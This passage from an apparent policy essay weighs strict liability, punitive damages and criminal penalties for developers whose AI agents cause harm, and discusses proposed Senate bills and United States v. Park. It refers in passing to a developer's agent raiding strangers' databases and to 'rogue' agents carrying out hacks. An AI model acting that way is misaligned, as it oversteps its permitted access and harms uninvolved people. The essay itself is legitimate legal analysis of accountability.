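American law has no general equivalent. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, but rarely add new activities to that category. Product liability is partly strict, but courts have usually not treated stand-alone software as a product. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. Ohm encouraged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for AI developers.

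Strict liability would let victims be compensated without any finding about the managers' attitude. A victim who can be compensated only by proving fault has to spend years looking for emails, and if she proves that the developer acted wilfully, its insurer may no longer have to pay. Strict liability would also give Northmoor a reason to install any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents, whether or not anyone there had read the test report.

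Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that this incentive weakens when the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns. If a company worth $10 billion plans a release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million, and on financial grounds alone it would turn down a $50 million safeguard that eliminated the danger.

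Strict liability also leaves open whether anyone deserves blame. A careful developer and an indifferent one owe the same damages for the same injury. That is fair to the victim, who was hurt just as badly either way, but it gives the public no way to condemn a company that knew its agent was raiding strangers' databases and accepted it. This is why the Raines' lawyers plead strict liability and also seek punitive damages, which still require them to prove conscious disregard.

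### Criminal liability

The senators behind the Hawley–Murphy bill argue mainly that it would deter harm. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they said that civil and criminal liability would give companies more incentive to stop rogue agents. Murphy has said that executives could face prison. Shareholders and insurers bear the damages, and a rich company can treat them as a cost of doing business, but an executive can't pass on a prison sentence. The threat of prison also still deters executives when the possible damage exceeds the company's assets.

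There is precedent for convicting executives without proving that they knew of a danger. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses. Under federal food law, it was enough that he had the authority to prevent the problem and failed to. But he was fined only $250, and a rule that seems tolerable for a small fine may be hard to defend when the penalty is years in prison.

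Some objections are about policy more than guilt. Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee warned against falling behind China. This is a reason to worry about any burdensome rule, but it would be a strange reason to excuse someone who knowingly accepted harm to strangers. Employees who fear prosecution may also refuse to talk to investigators after an accident, when everyone else needs to learn from what they saw. This problem is worst if ordinary mistakes are crimes, because then almost everyone involved has something to fear.

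The objection about guilt is harder to answer. Under a "should have known" standard, a court could imprison someone for carelessness about a technology whose makers are still discovering how it fails. Criminal law does sometimes punish negligence, especially when people die, but hacking offenses have so far required intention, and the Hawley–Murphy bill would remove that requirement for developers alone. It would be better to compensate victims through strict liability and reserve criminal charges for cases where someone with authority knew of a specific fault in the agent and left it running. Everyone convicted under that rule would have had a warning and a chance to act on it, though prosecutors would win fewer cases and some indifferent executives would escape because nobody had told them.
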